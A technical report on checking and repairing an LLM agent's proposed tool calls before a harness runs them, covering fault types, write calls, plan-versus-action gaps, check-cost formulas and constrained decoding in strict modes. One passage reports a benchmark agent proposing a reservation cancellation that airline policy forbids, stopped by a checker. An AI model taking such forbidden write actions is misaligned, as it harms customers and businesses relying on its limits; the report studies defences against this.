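# Validating and repairing an LLM agent's proposed actions before they run

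## How an agent's plan becomes a tool call

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and lets the model choose each step. The model produces only text, so to look up an order or issue a refund, it writes a *tool call*, which gives a tool's name and arguments in a format that software can read. Software called the *harness* passes the model its context, reads the tool calls, runs them and returns the results. Validation and repair happen after the model writes a call and before the harness runs it, when software or a person can still inspect, correct or refuse the call.

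The interval between proposing a tool call and running it matters because a wrong call can have direct effects, such as paying out a mistaken refund, whereas a reader can ignore a wrong sentence in a chat window.

### One turn through the harness

Consider the support agent of an online shop, which can look up orders, arrange exchanges and issue refunds. The developer describes each tool in a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments, their types and which of them are required. For refunds it might look like this:

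```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pay money back to the customer for an order.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
      "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "USD"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency"]
  }
}
```

When a customer writes in about order 4711, the harness sends the model the message, the earlier conversation, the shop's instructions and the tool schemas. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives a tool's schema and later its result, but never its code. If the shop refunds orders only within 30 days, and neither the schema nor the instructions mention this limit, the model doesn't have that information. Schemas also take up room in the model's input. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide suggests offering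 fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, and advises against making the model fill in arguments that the application already has. In its example, the developer has removed the order number from a refund tool's arguments because the application can supply it.

The model may now write this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {"order_id": "4711", "amount": "25,00", "currency": "EUR"}
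}
```

The layout is Anthropic's. OpenAI's models return the arguments as a string that itself contains JSON, so there the harness has to decode the string before it can look at the amount. Either way the harness matches the name to a function in the shop's own code, runs that function with the arguments, and packs whatever comes back into a result with the same `id`. The `id` is necessary because one model output can contain several calls, and OpenAI tells developers to assume that it does. If the refund function rejects the amount, the result might be:

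```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "content": "Error: amount must be a number, for example 25.00",
  "is_error": true
}
```

The harness adds this result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which can then write a corrected call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude models retry an invalid call two or three times before apologising to the user. The loop continues until the model answers without calling a tool or something else stops it, such as a length limit or a refusal. The alternation of reasoning and tool calls goes back to ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) credits ReAct with making the pattern standard practice.

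Two features of this loop affect what a check can do. First, *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that work on shared data, describes the agent's context as append-only, meaning that each step adds text to the history. The model's information about order 4711 is therefore a copy from the last time it read the record. If a human colleague refunds the order in the meantime, the copy is out of date until the harness fetches a new one. Second, tool calls are the agent's only channel to the outside, which makes checks easier to write because every action has to pass through one place.

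Some tools, such as web search, are an exception because the model's provider runs their code on its own servers. Anthropic notes that execution is usually complete by the time the application receives the response. A checker inside the shop's application therefore cannot hold back these calls, though it can hold back a call to `issue_refund`, which runs in the shop's own code.

### Four faults in one refund

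The refund call will serve as the running example, in this shorter notation:

`issue_refund(order_id="4711", amount="25,00", currency="EUR")`

It may contain any of four faults, alone or together.

| Fault | In the example | What a check has to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The amount is a string with a decimal comma | The schema |
| Environment | The shop has already refunded the order | The order record |
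| Rule | The refund period has passed | The shop's policy and the date of delivery |
| Request | The customer wanted an exchange | The conversation |

Only the fault of form is visible in the call itself. Once someone has changed `"25,00"` to `25.00`, the text of the call is the same whether the order is eligible, already refunded, too old, or one that the customer hoped to swap for another size. A program that compares calls with schemas will pass all of these. (Some providers can rule out most faults of form while the model is still writing, by a technique called constrained decoding. It does nothing for the others.)

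The request is the hardest of the four to check, because the evidence is ordinary language and the tools may look alike. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop. The shop's return tool takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method, and its exchange tool takes the same things plus the replacement items. If a customer wants an exchange and the agent picks the return tool, the call is still complete and well-formed, and the order is real. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the customer cannot simply try again.

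The faults also need different responses. A decimal comma has an obvious correction, but a second refund for the same order doesn't, so the agent should drop that call. If the refund period has expired, the agent should refuse the refund or refer the request to a person with authority to make an exception. If the customer wanted an exchange, the agent should use a different tool.

### Read calls, write calls and pending actions

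Write calls need this scrutiny more than read calls do. A *read call* fetches information, such as the order record. A *write call* changes something outside the model, for example by issuing a refund, cancelling an order or sending an email. A mistaken read usually wastes a little time, and the agent can read again, but a mistaken write can do damage. Writes are also common. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later version of τ-bench, 104 of the 114 retail tasks and 26 of the 50 airline tasks need at least one write call.

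Some writes are also unsafe to repeat. *CoAgent* distinguishes writes that build on existing data, such as adding an entry to a list. Refunds work this way in many systems, so if the connection drops after the shop has paid but before the confirmation arrives, a harness that retries may pay twice.

A harness can identify which tools write by using the marks defined in the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools. A tool's author can mark it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. An unmarked tool is assumed to write, to be capable of destroying data and to be unsafe to repeat. But the standard treats every mark as a hint, and nothing stops an author from marking a refund tool as read-only. A developer who wants to skip checks on read calls therefore has to trust the marks or review the tools by hand.

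A call that has been proposed but not yet run is a *pending action*. A recorded run in *LedgerAgent* shows why the distinction is useful. A simulated customer demands that an airline agent cancel a reservation and refund it. The agent reads the reservation, which is a basic economy ticket without insurance, booked more than 24 hours earlier, on flights that the airline has not cancelled. The airline's policy might have allowed a cancellation if any one of those facts were different, but it does not allow this one. The agent has all of this in its context and proposes the cancellation anyway. The call's only argument, the reservation number, is correct. A checker in the harness compares the pending call with the record, refuses it and returns the reason to the model. The agent then explains the policy to the customer and leaves the reservation unchanged, which the benchmark counts as the correct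 outcome.

### Success, clean failure and silent failure

A call that reaches its tool unchecked can end in three ways. It succeeds if it has the effect the task required. In a *clean failure*, the tool rejects the call or raises an error, nothing changes, and the agent can try again. In a *silent failure*, the call has the wrong effect and the tool raises no error.

The tool, as much as the agent, determines which of these outcomes a fault produces. If a refund function requires a number, it rejects `"25,00"`. If it accepts strings and strips out commas as thousands separators, it pays the customer 2,500 euros and reports success. Yao, Shinn and colleagues deliberately built this unevenness into τ-bench. Its airline policy covers both payment methods and baggage charges, but the software enforces only the payment-method rule. An agent that tries to use a payment method missing from the customer's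 profile gets an error, but one that miscounts how many bags the passenger must pay for still gets a booking, because the tool accepts whatever number the agent supplies.

Agents notice explicit errors much more often than wrong results that look normal. Kraishan ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and disturbed one tool at a chosen point in the run. The tool returned either an explicit error, such as a timeout or a complaint about an unknown argument, or a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an explicit error and in 58.8% of the runs with a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% somewhat overstates their ability to detect wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the undisturbed runs in which the call had succeeded. Instructing two of the models to check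 briefly after every call whether the result was as expected did not improve detection.

These faults were in the tools' outputs, and the agents' own calls were sound, so the percentages do not measure how often an agent notices its own bad refund. Stronger models are also available now. Agents probably miss their own errors for the same reason, though, because an agent that issues a wrong refund and receives "refund issued" gets no more warning than one that receives a wrong number. *LedgerAgent* addresses this for write calls by requiring a fresh read afterwards, and it updates its record of the environment only when a read call has returned the new state.

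A correct call that returns a correct result can still lead to a wrong outcome. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, argues that silent failures are a property of the whole chain, which consists of the agent, the service and the wrapper software between them. If the wrapper drops a qualifier from the service's result, such as the organism a biological finding applies to, the agent may draw a false conclusion even though each component worked as designed.

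### Wrong plans, and right plans that become wrong actions

A model often writes out what it intends to do before it writes a tool call. For longer tasks, this can be an explicit plan of which tools to use. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) studies plans for answering business questions from call-centre data. Each step of a plan consists of a tool, an instruction for it, and a list of the earlier steps that must finish first. Because steps can depend only on earlier ones, the plan has no circular dependencies. Steps that do not depend on each other can run at the same time. One example compares two kinds of quality score for unresolved calls in which the customer's mood improved. The plan first queries a database for unresolved calls, then searches their transcripts for the change in mood, and extracts the matching call numbers. The next two steps query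 the database for one kind of score each, and they can run at the same time because both need only those numbers. The last step waits for both queries and compares the scores.

Nathan and colleagues had 14 models write plans for 500 such questions and compared each plan with a reference that human annotators had verified. Even the best model on this measure, OpenAI's o3-mini, came very close to the reference on just under half of the questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, a language model graded the plans, and nobody executed them, so the exact figure is weak evidence about current agents. The result is still useful here because it measures planning alone, and a plan with a wrong tool or a missing dependency leads to wrong calls even if the model follows every step exactly.

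Conversely, a model can fail to carry out a good plan. The best evidence comes from agents that operate phones by tapping and typing. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored separately whether the reasoning and the action at each step pointed to the correct next action. In 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, correct reasoning with a wrong action was more common than the reverse. Larger models did better, but even at 72 billion parameters, more than 10% of steps had correct reasoning and a wrong action.

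Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, call this the execution gap and train a model to close it. In one of their examples, the model's reasoning states that it will tap a visible "+" button, and its action launches an app. The way these models generate text explains how that can happen. Given the input *x*, the model first produces its reasoning *z* and then an action *a*:

π(z, a | x) = π(z | x) · π(a | x, z)

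The plan in *z* makes some actions more probable than others but does not determine the action *a*, so a wrong action can follow a correct plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make this worse, because when the final action is wrong, it usually lowers the probability of every token in the response, including those that expressed a correct plan. PACT finds responses in which the plan agrees with a reference action but the emitted action does not. It removes the penalty from the plan's tokens, then trains the model to prefer the reference action to the wrong one it emitted, given the same reasoning.

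On AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, the share of actions that matched the model's stated plan rose from 83.71% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 89.74% with PACT. On AndroidWorld, where the agent has to finish whole tasks, the number completed rose from 70 to 80 out of 116. A smaller experiment isolates the step from plan to action. Cai and colleagues took 23 screens on which the ordinary model had stated a valid plan but launched an app instead of following it. They gave both models each screen and the ordinary model's exact reasoning, and had them write only the action. The PACT model chose the reference action on all 23 screens, and the ordinary model now chose it on 13. The set is small and consists of the ordinary model's failures, but it shows that the same plan can lead the same model to a different action on a second attempt.

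Both studies cover taps and swipes rather than JSON tool calls, and neither measures how often a shop's agent plans an exchange and then writes `issue_refund`. But that agent also generates its call token by token after its reasoning, so its call could also differ from its plan. Checking for this mismatch is tempting because a checker needs only the agent's output, which already includes the plan.

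But agreement with the plan is a weak test of correctness. If the model plans an exchange but calls `issue_refund`, the comparison catches the error. If it misread the customer's request and planned a refund from the start, the call matches the plan and the wrong refund goes through. Dong, Zhou and colleagues found cases where the reasoning was wrong but the action was right. In those cases, the comparison would raise a false alarm, and a repair that forced the action to follow the plan would introduce an error.

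## Choosing between a single structured call and step-by-step checking

A developer has to decide how much the harness should check the model's output before running a tool. The harness can run the output immediately or check every action first. Checking takes time and money, and it sometimes turns a correct action into a wrong one, so checking every action isn't necessarily safer.

### Three ways to run the same task

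Suppose a customer wants a refund for one damaged item in order 4711. The agent has to look up the order, find the item's price and issue the refund.

With a *single structured call*, the model writes a complete call or list of calls in one output, and the harness runs it without checking its content further. This works for the refund only if the price is already in the conversation, because the model has to write the amount before it sees the order.

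With a *whole plan*, the model writes all the steps first and leaves placeholders for values it does not know yet. For example, the plan might look up the order and pass the item's price from the result to `issue_refund`. Ordinary code fills in the placeholders and runs the steps without calling the model again.

In a *checking loop*, the model proposes one action at a time and sees each result before proposing the next, as in ReAct. Unlike ReAct, the loop includes a *check*, which is any test that passes or flags a pending action before the harness runs it. If the check flags the action, the harness may attempt a *repair*, which replaces the action with a corrected one, either by a fixed rule or by asking a model again.

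| | Single structured call | Whole plan | Checking loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls for *n* actions | 1, plus 1 to write the answer | Usually 2, for planning and answering | At least *n* + 1, plus repairs and any checks by a model |
| What an intermediate result can change | Nothing before the answer | Values and branches that the plan foresaw | Any later action |
| Last chance to stop a wrong action | The tool itself | Before the plan starts, or at a stop written into it | Before each action |

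The loop's cost grows faster than its number of steps because the harness usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total input then grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 500 tokens, ten steps require 27,500 tokens of input and twenty require 105,000. If the harness instead passes each step only the earlier results it depends on, total input grows in proportion to the number of steps.

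According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a check written in code takes microseconds, while a judgement by a language model takes seconds and adds the price of the tokens. Most of the delay in a loop therefore comes from calling models.

### What a plan loses by not seeing results

*PROFILE-THEN-REASON* (Enabe, 2026) has the model write the whole plan in one call, as a sequence of tool calls with rules for running them. An argument marked `auto` takes its value from earlier results. A branch rule adjusts an argument if the results meet a stated condition, and a recovery rule retries a failed call with different arguments. Code runs the sequence and then computes a trust score, which starts at 1 and drops for failed calls, empty results and similar problems. If the score is too low, the model may revise the plan once, and the code runs the revised version. A final model call writes the answer,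 so the model runs two or three times, however long the plan is.

Enabe compared this design with a ReAct loop of up to eight steps on six sets of questions with four models, using 50 questions per combination. Both designs could search Wikipedia and look up passages. The plan gave more exact answers in 16 of the 24 combinations and cost $6.29 in total, versus $7.12 for the loop. It led by an average of 26.5 points on TriviaQA, where a short search is usually enough, but trailed by 13 points on HotPotQA. A typical HotPotQA question asks where the director of a certain film went to university, so the second search needs a name from the first. A plan can include a placeholder for the name, but the search returns prose, and picking out the right name usually takes a model.

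The plan's lead is probably inflated. On one question set, NQ-Open, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 38% of the questions with a plan and none with the loop. A score of zero suggests a faulty baseline, or answers in a format the scoring rejected, more than a real disadvantage of working step by step. Enabe also ran each combination only once, and with 50 questions, a difference of less than ten points may be due to chance. The HotPotQA result is easier to believe because it goes against the design Enabe proposes and has an obvious cause.

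The tools in this comparison only read data. The trust score comes after the tools have run, which would be too late to stop a refund. A shop using such plans would have to pause them before every write call.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of planning on the same 300 tasks. Twelve models either wrote a complete plan or, given the history of a partly finished task, proposed the next action. On average, a language model judged 42.3% of the whole plans and 76.1% of the next actions to be right, a gap of 33.9 points. The gap was 7.3 points for GPT-5 and 5.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models may have narrowed it further.

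This comparison favours the next action, since one action offers fewer chances for a mistake than a whole plan. GPT-5 got 87.3% of next actions and 80.0% of whole plans right. If a task needed two actions and their errors were independent, both would be right only 76% of the time. So we can't conclude from these figures that a loop would finish more tasks, although a loop does give the agent a chance to detect and correct a mistake.

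Irrelevant tools also hurt whole plans more than next actions. When Sun and colleagues added between two and ten tools that looked suitable but were not, GPT-5's score fell by 22.0 points on whole plans and 6.7 on next actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 12.3 and 0.9. A model writing a whole plan has to choose a tool many times, so a crowded tool list gives it more chances to choose badly.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a current model, GPT-6 Astra. Solving a chain of mathematics problems in one model call used much less input than solving it step by step, but was less reliable.

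### How errors multiply

A call is right only if all its fields are right. If each of *n* fields is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then

P(all right) = pⁿ

Ten fields that are each right 95% of the time give 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so four calls in ten contain at least one error.

Errors compound across steps in the same way. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5 predict the next one, two or three actions of a task. It was right 87.3%, 77.7% and 67.3% of the time, respectively. Squaring and cubing 87.3% gives 76.3% and 66.6%, close to the measured rates for two and three actions.

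Independence is only an assumption, though, and the exact rule does not need it. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, write the probability as a product:

P(all right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that field *i* is right, given that all earlier fields are right. If errors tend to occur together, the later factors are higher than the overall accuracy, so the simple formula underestimates the chance that every field is right.

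Ray and Barres (2026) provide a test of the assumption in *TAU-ELICITATION*. In their benchmark, τ-Elicitation, voice agents call simulated customers to collect missing database entries, such as names, addresses and medications. An entry counts only if it matches the correct text exactly. In calls with three fields, 75% of the fields were right. If errors were independent, 42% of these calls would have been fully right, but 53% were, so the errors clustered somewhat. Under the exact rule, these figures imply that each further field was right about 84% of the time once the earlier fields were right. If the errors had clustered completely, 75% of the calls would have been fully right, so the result is closer to independence than to complete clustering.

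It makes sense that mishearings cluster within a phone call, because an unfamiliar voice or a bad line affects every field. Two of the agents had success rates 27 and 28 points higher with the callers' voices they handled best than with those they handled worst. An agent that received the same tasks as text passed all of them. A shop's text agent makes other kinds of mistakes, which may cluster more or less than mishearings do.

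Ray and Barres also tried checking each field before the agent could move to the next. On matched tasks with several fields, validation and retries together raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. The share of correct fields rose less, from 78% to 86%. The experiment does not separate the effect of validation from that of retries, and Ray and Barres describe this part of their study as formative.

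How much retries help depends heavily on which errors validation can detect. Petrov and colleagues calculate that a record with twenty fields, each 97% accurate, is fully correct 54% of the time, and that a second attempt at each wrong field would raise this to 98%. This assumes that validation catches every wrong value. If it catches only half of them, and retries are also 97% accurate, the figure is 73%. A format check, for example, rejects 31 February but accepts a real date that the model copied from the wrong line.

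Petrov and colleagues had models turn insurance claims into structured records. In a single pass, the models scored between 95% and 97% on individual fields (measured by F1, which penalises both missing and invented values), but got only 34% to 62% of whole claims entirely right. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by two points on fields but by 28 on whole claims.

Petrov and colleagues work for xmemory, whose system identifies which objects a text describes, then which fields each object has, and then the fields' values, validating and retrying along the way. It got 50.0% of the claims entirely right, or 62.7% with a language model added as a judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61.7% in one pass. The one-point difference is well within the variation between runs, so on this test the choice of model mattered as much as all the validation.

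### When a check pays

Whether a check raises the share of right actions depends on five quantities. A *false alarm* is a right action that the check flags.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of proposed actions that are wrong | 0.20 or 0.02 |
| *d* | Share of wrong actions that the check flags | 0.8 |
| *r* | Share of flagged wrong actions that repair puts right | 0.6 |
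| *f* | Share of right actions that the check flags | 0.1 |
| *h* | Share of false alarms that end in a wrong action | 0.2 |

Without a check, the share of right actions is 1 − *q*. The check flags a share *qd* of all actions correctly, and repair rescues *qdr*. It also flags (1 − *q*)*f* by mistake, and of these (1 − *q*)*fh* end up wrong. The overall change in the share of right actions is

change = qdr − (1 − q)fh

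With the example values, the same check and repair help a weak agent but harm a strong one. If one action in five is wrong, the net effect is 0.096 − 0.016, a gain of 8 percentage points. If one in fifty is wrong, it is 0.0096 − 0.0196, a loss of 1 point.

Setting the change to zero gives the error rate at which the check breaks even:

q* = fh / (dr + fh)

With the example values, which are only illustrative, this is 4%. The calculation assumes that every action is either right or wrong, that all errors matter equally, and that *d*, *r*, *f* and *h* stay the same as the agent improves. The last assumption is doubtful, because a better agent's remaining errors are often the hardest to detect.

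### What the rates look like in practice

Martín-Abellán and Kröll (2026), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data*, studied retries on a task where false alarms can do no harm. Over five runs, models turned 49 questions about electricity meters into database queries. If the database rejected a query, the harness passed the error message back to the model, which could retry up to twice. A correct query runs without an error, so it never triggers a retry that could break it. In the formula, *f* is therefore zero and only the gain *qdr* remains.

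For a small 9-billion-parameter model working as a single agent, retries raised the share of queries that ran by 22.4 percentage points, but the share that returned the right data rose by only 8.2 points. These figures compare the first and last attempts within the same runs. Separate runs with and without retries differed less. Without retries, 53.5% of queries ran and 32.7% returned the right data, compared with 68.6% and 36.3% with retries. Chance differences between runs affect this second comparison, so the first better measures the effect of retries.

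With a 397-billion-parameter model, over 95% of the queries ran on the first attempt. Retries added at most 1.6 percentage points to the share that ran and 0.4 percentage points to the share that were correct.

The formula helps explain both results. The published figures imply that about 72% of the small model's first attempts were wrong, the database rejected about three quarters of these, and retries corrected about 15% of the rejected ones. Multiplying these rates gives the 8-point gain. The large model still got about 45% of the queries wrong, but the database flagged only about 3% of those because almost all of them ran. Catching the rest would require checking what a query means.

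Retries also add little time when they are rare. The median response time rose from 22.5 to 31.9 seconds for the small model, but only from 27.6 to 28.2 seconds for the large one. However, the database could serve as the check because these queries only read data. Running a refund to see whether it fails is safe only if a failed refund never leaves partial changes behind.

Most checks that run before an action raise false alarms. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested code that inspects shell commands, taking a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command. On 9,930 commands, it flagged 95.8% of the invalid ones and 10.0% of the valid ones. When the code abstained on one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it missed no more errors than before. A narrower version, which checks only the syntax and whether the program exists, flagged half of the invalid commands and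 none of the valid ones.

Althoubi deliberately made four fifths of these commands invalid. If only 2% were invalid, 78% of the flags would be false alarms even at the lower rate of 7.0%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, concludes that checking citations with a language model is worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the flags afterwards.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the agent reacts to it. Sun and colleagues had six open models review and revise their own answers, with and without a list of typical errors. Self-review helped in 11 of 12 cases for whole plans, which were mostly wrong to begin with, but did harm in 10 of 12 for next actions, which were mostly right. Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 78.0% to 67.3% when it reviewed its next actions without the list. Its revisions must have made at least 14% of its right actions wrong,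 and more if they also corrected some wrong ones. In the example above, the corresponding figure, *fh*, is 2%. Feedback from a separate critic never lowered the score for next actions and raised it in 11 of the 12 cases. Self-review is therefore a poor default when the model's action is probably right.

Repair can also be less effective than the example assumes. When the voice agents in τ-Elicitation verified entries they had captured wrongly, only 24% to 37% of those entries ended up right. If *r* is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the example check breaks even at an error rate of about 8%.

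### When some errors cost more than others

The formula counts a mistaken refund of 2,500 euros and a mistaken lookup as one error each. It also gives no credit for refusing a wrong action that repair cannot fix, although refusing a mistaken refund is usually much better than issuing it.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calculates net value by adding the value of additional successes to the losses avoided when fewer failed tasks pass as finished, then subtracting the extra running cost. By this measure, a check can be worth having even if the agent completes slightly fewer tasks, as long as the check prevents enough expensive mistakes.

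A check is also useless if its result would not change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives this for agents that act on remembered facts, and the same reasoning applies to refunds. Suppose that 10% of proposed refunds are wrong, that a check correctly classifies 90% of right refunds and 90% of wrong ones, and that handing a case to a human colleague costs 5 euros. If the check passes a refund, its chance of being wrong falls to 1.2%. If the check flags it, the chance rises to 50%.

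If a wrong refund costs less than 10 euros, paying it is cheaper than handing it over to a colleague, even when the check flags it. If a wrong refund costs more than 410 euros, the colleague should decide even when the refund passes the check. Between those limits, the result of the check can change what the harness should do. For a loss of 100 euros, the check saves 3.10 euros per refund compared with always asking the colleague, so it is worth running if it costs less than that.

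### Which tasks suit which option

A single structured call suits tasks, such as looking up an order, where the model already has every value it needs and a mistake has minor consequences or makes the call fail without side effects. A code check that never flags a correct call, such as a test for a missing required field, is still worth adding because it adds almost no overhead. A review by a second model call is harder to justify if the agent rarely gets such calls wrong.

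A whole plan suits longer tasks in which the steps are predictable and the results only supply values, such as a weekly report that fetches the same figures from the same three tables. The plan saves model calls, and a developer can inspect all of it before it runs. It is a poor choice if the agent must interpret one result before deciding what to do next, or must choose from a long list of similar tools.

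A checking loop suits tasks where the result of one step can change later steps, and tasks with write calls that are hard to undo. It is most useful when the agent makes errors often enough that catching them outweighs the false alarms, and the check has evidence that the agent lacked or overlooked. For a refund, that evidence might be a fresh copy of the order record.

If the harness can return to an earlier state after an error, it can check several steps of a loop at once instead of checking each one. Frequent checks add overhead, but with rare checks the agent has to redo more work when one fails. Zhao and colleagues derive the interval that best balances the two. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, their formula identified the interval with the lowest total overhead at every level of checking overhead they tried. An action that can't be undone, such as paying a refund, still needs to be checked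 before it runs.

Many tasks call for both approaches. The shop's agent can look up the order and the item's price in a plan with no model calls in between, and the harness can then hold `issue_refund` as a pending action. Small refunds might need only checks in code, while larger ones also go to a model or a person for review.

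## Getting the form of a call right

A developer can prevent errors in a call's form while the model is writing it, or let the model write freely and repair the call afterwards. Both methods handle bracket and type errors well, but both can also turn a call that would have failed cleanly into one that runs and does the wrong thing, such as paying out the wrong amount.

### Constrained decoding, token by token

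A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. *Constrained decoding* limits the choice to tokens that keep the output valid.

The provider first turns the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that describes every valid output. A simplified grammar for the refund tool looks like this:

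```
call     → {"order_id": string, "amount": number, "currency": currency}
currency → "EUR" | "USD"
```

This step can take up to about 90 seconds the first time a schema is used, according to AWS, which hosts models from several companies. AWS then keeps the grammar for 24 hours.

While the model writes, the software keeps track of its place in the grammar. After `"amount":` only a number can follow, so the software *masks* the quotation mark, which means that it sets the probability of that token to zero. Suppose the model had given 70% to the quotation mark (the start of `"25,00"`), 27% to `25` and 3% to `2500`. Masking leaves only the two numbers, and the software scales their probabilities up to 90% and 10%. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as

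p_masked(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) ∝ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) · 1[xₜ is valid]

Here xₜ is the next token and x₍<ₜ₎ is the text so far. The last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other.

A finished call therefore parses and contains every field the schema requires, each with a value of an allowed type. But its values can still be wrong, and so can the choice of tool.

In *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems*, Zhou and Chan (2026) measured how often correctly formatted output also had the right content. Their models sorted requests into four categories and returned each decision as a small JSON record. The study covered 48 configurations with 324 requests each, 15,552 in all. When OpenAI and Gemini models wrote JSON in the standard way, every record was valid, but only about 86% named the right category, so a format check would have missed the errors in the other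 14%.

### How masking can hide an error

Lee and colleagues describe masking as short-sighted, because it removes only the tokens that would break the grammar immediately. Suppose a model is entering a refund of 24.50 euros, has written `"amount": 24`, and is likely to write a decimal comma next. The grammar allows a comma there because JSON uses commas to separate fields. Once the software picks it, the grammar allows only the next field name, so the 50 cents are lost.

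For example, suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to the comma and 40% to the decimal point. After a comma, it assigns 99% to `50` and 1% to the next field name.

| Output | No mask | Token masking | Grammar-aligned decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.50, correct | 40% | 40% | 98.5% |
| 24, valid but wrong | 0.6% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 24,50, invalid JSON | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |

Without a mask, the most common error is an invalid call, which the harness can detect. If the harness then lets the model try again with the same odds, the chance of a correct refund rises to 64%. With a mask, the chance stays at 40%, and the harness detects none of the errors.

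Grammar-aligned decoding, in the last column, discards whole outputs that are invalid and keeps the valid ones in their original proportions. Sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical, so existing methods approximate it.

The pattern in the first two columns is general. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the valid tokens at step *t*. Masking divides each valid token's probability by Zₜ, which is at most 1, so for any complete valid call *x*

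p_masked(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) / Zₜ ≥ p(x)

Masking therefore never makes the correct call less likely on a single attempt. But it redistributes the probability of invalid outputs among valid ones, some of which are wrong.

Required fields carry a similar risk. If the customer has not given an order number and the model starts writing a refund call anyway, the grammar forces it to put some string in `order_id`. If the schema also allows `null`, the model can leave the field empty, and the harness can then ask the customer for the number.

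A tighter format can prevent the loss of cents. If the schema defines the amount as text matching the pattern `^\d+\.\d{2}$`, only a digit or a decimal point can follow `24`, and code can convert the finished text to a number in only one way. Anthropic accepts simple patterns like this in its schemas. OpenAI accepts them as grammars for tools that take plain text, but warns that a model forced too far from its usual output may write long, repetitive text that is valid but wrong.

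### What strict modes cover

At both companies, a developer turns on constrained decoding for a tool by adding `"strict": true` to its definition. The refund schema at the start of this report would need one more line, `"additionalProperties": false`, which rules out fields that the schema does not list.

OpenAI's strict mode also needs every field to be marked as required. A developer makes a field optional by allowing it to be `null`. If a schema breaks these rules and the developer has requested strict mode, OpenAI rejects the request. If the developer has omitted the setting, the result depends on the interface. The Responses interface tries to adapt the schema and, if that fails, falls back to ordinary generation and reports `strict: false` for the tool. The Chat Completions interface is not strict by default. A developer who assumes that strict mode is on should therefore check the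 returned value. OpenAI also turns strict mode off when a fine-tuned model writes several calls in one turn.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* promises that the tool's name will be valid and its arguments will match the schema. Its example is a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers and always receives `2`, never `"2"` or `"two"`. It adds that developers no longer need to validate and retry calls, but Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, which documents the same mechanism in more detail, lists several cases where validation still helps:

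- The grammar cannot enforce numerical limits or limits on the length of text. A rule that refunds must be at least one cent does not stop the model from writing −25.
- Text chosen from a fixed list may come back with different capitals, such as "Damaged Item" for "Damaged item", and no error appears.
- If the model refuses a request or reaches its token limit, the output may not match the schema.

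OpenAI's *Structured outputs* gives the same warning about refusals and token limits. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, a separate `refusal` value lets the harness recognise a refusal without parsing it.

Some of Anthropic's software libraries work around the missing limits by removing a rule such as `minimum` from the schema, copying it into the field's description for the model to read, and then checking the response against the original schema. A developer who sends a schema with such a rule without this conversion gets an error.

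Anthropic also caps a request at 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type, because complex schemas produce very large grammars. Each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar. Anthropic suggests that developers with more than 20 tools keep strict mode for the tools where a schema violation would cause real problems. In the shop, `issue_refund` should get strict mode before the order lookup does.

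### Does a fixed format make answers worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models gave less accurate answers when they had to write structured output. Much of the later research attributed the drop to masking and looked for better decoding methods. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models also lose accuracy because a rigid schema leaves them little room to write out the intermediate steps they may need to solve a problem. The result can be a "wrong answer, valid schema".

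By contrast, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that masking does no harm as long as the prompt and the expected format stay the same. That fits the inequality above, but it leaves open whether asking for the format itself does harm.

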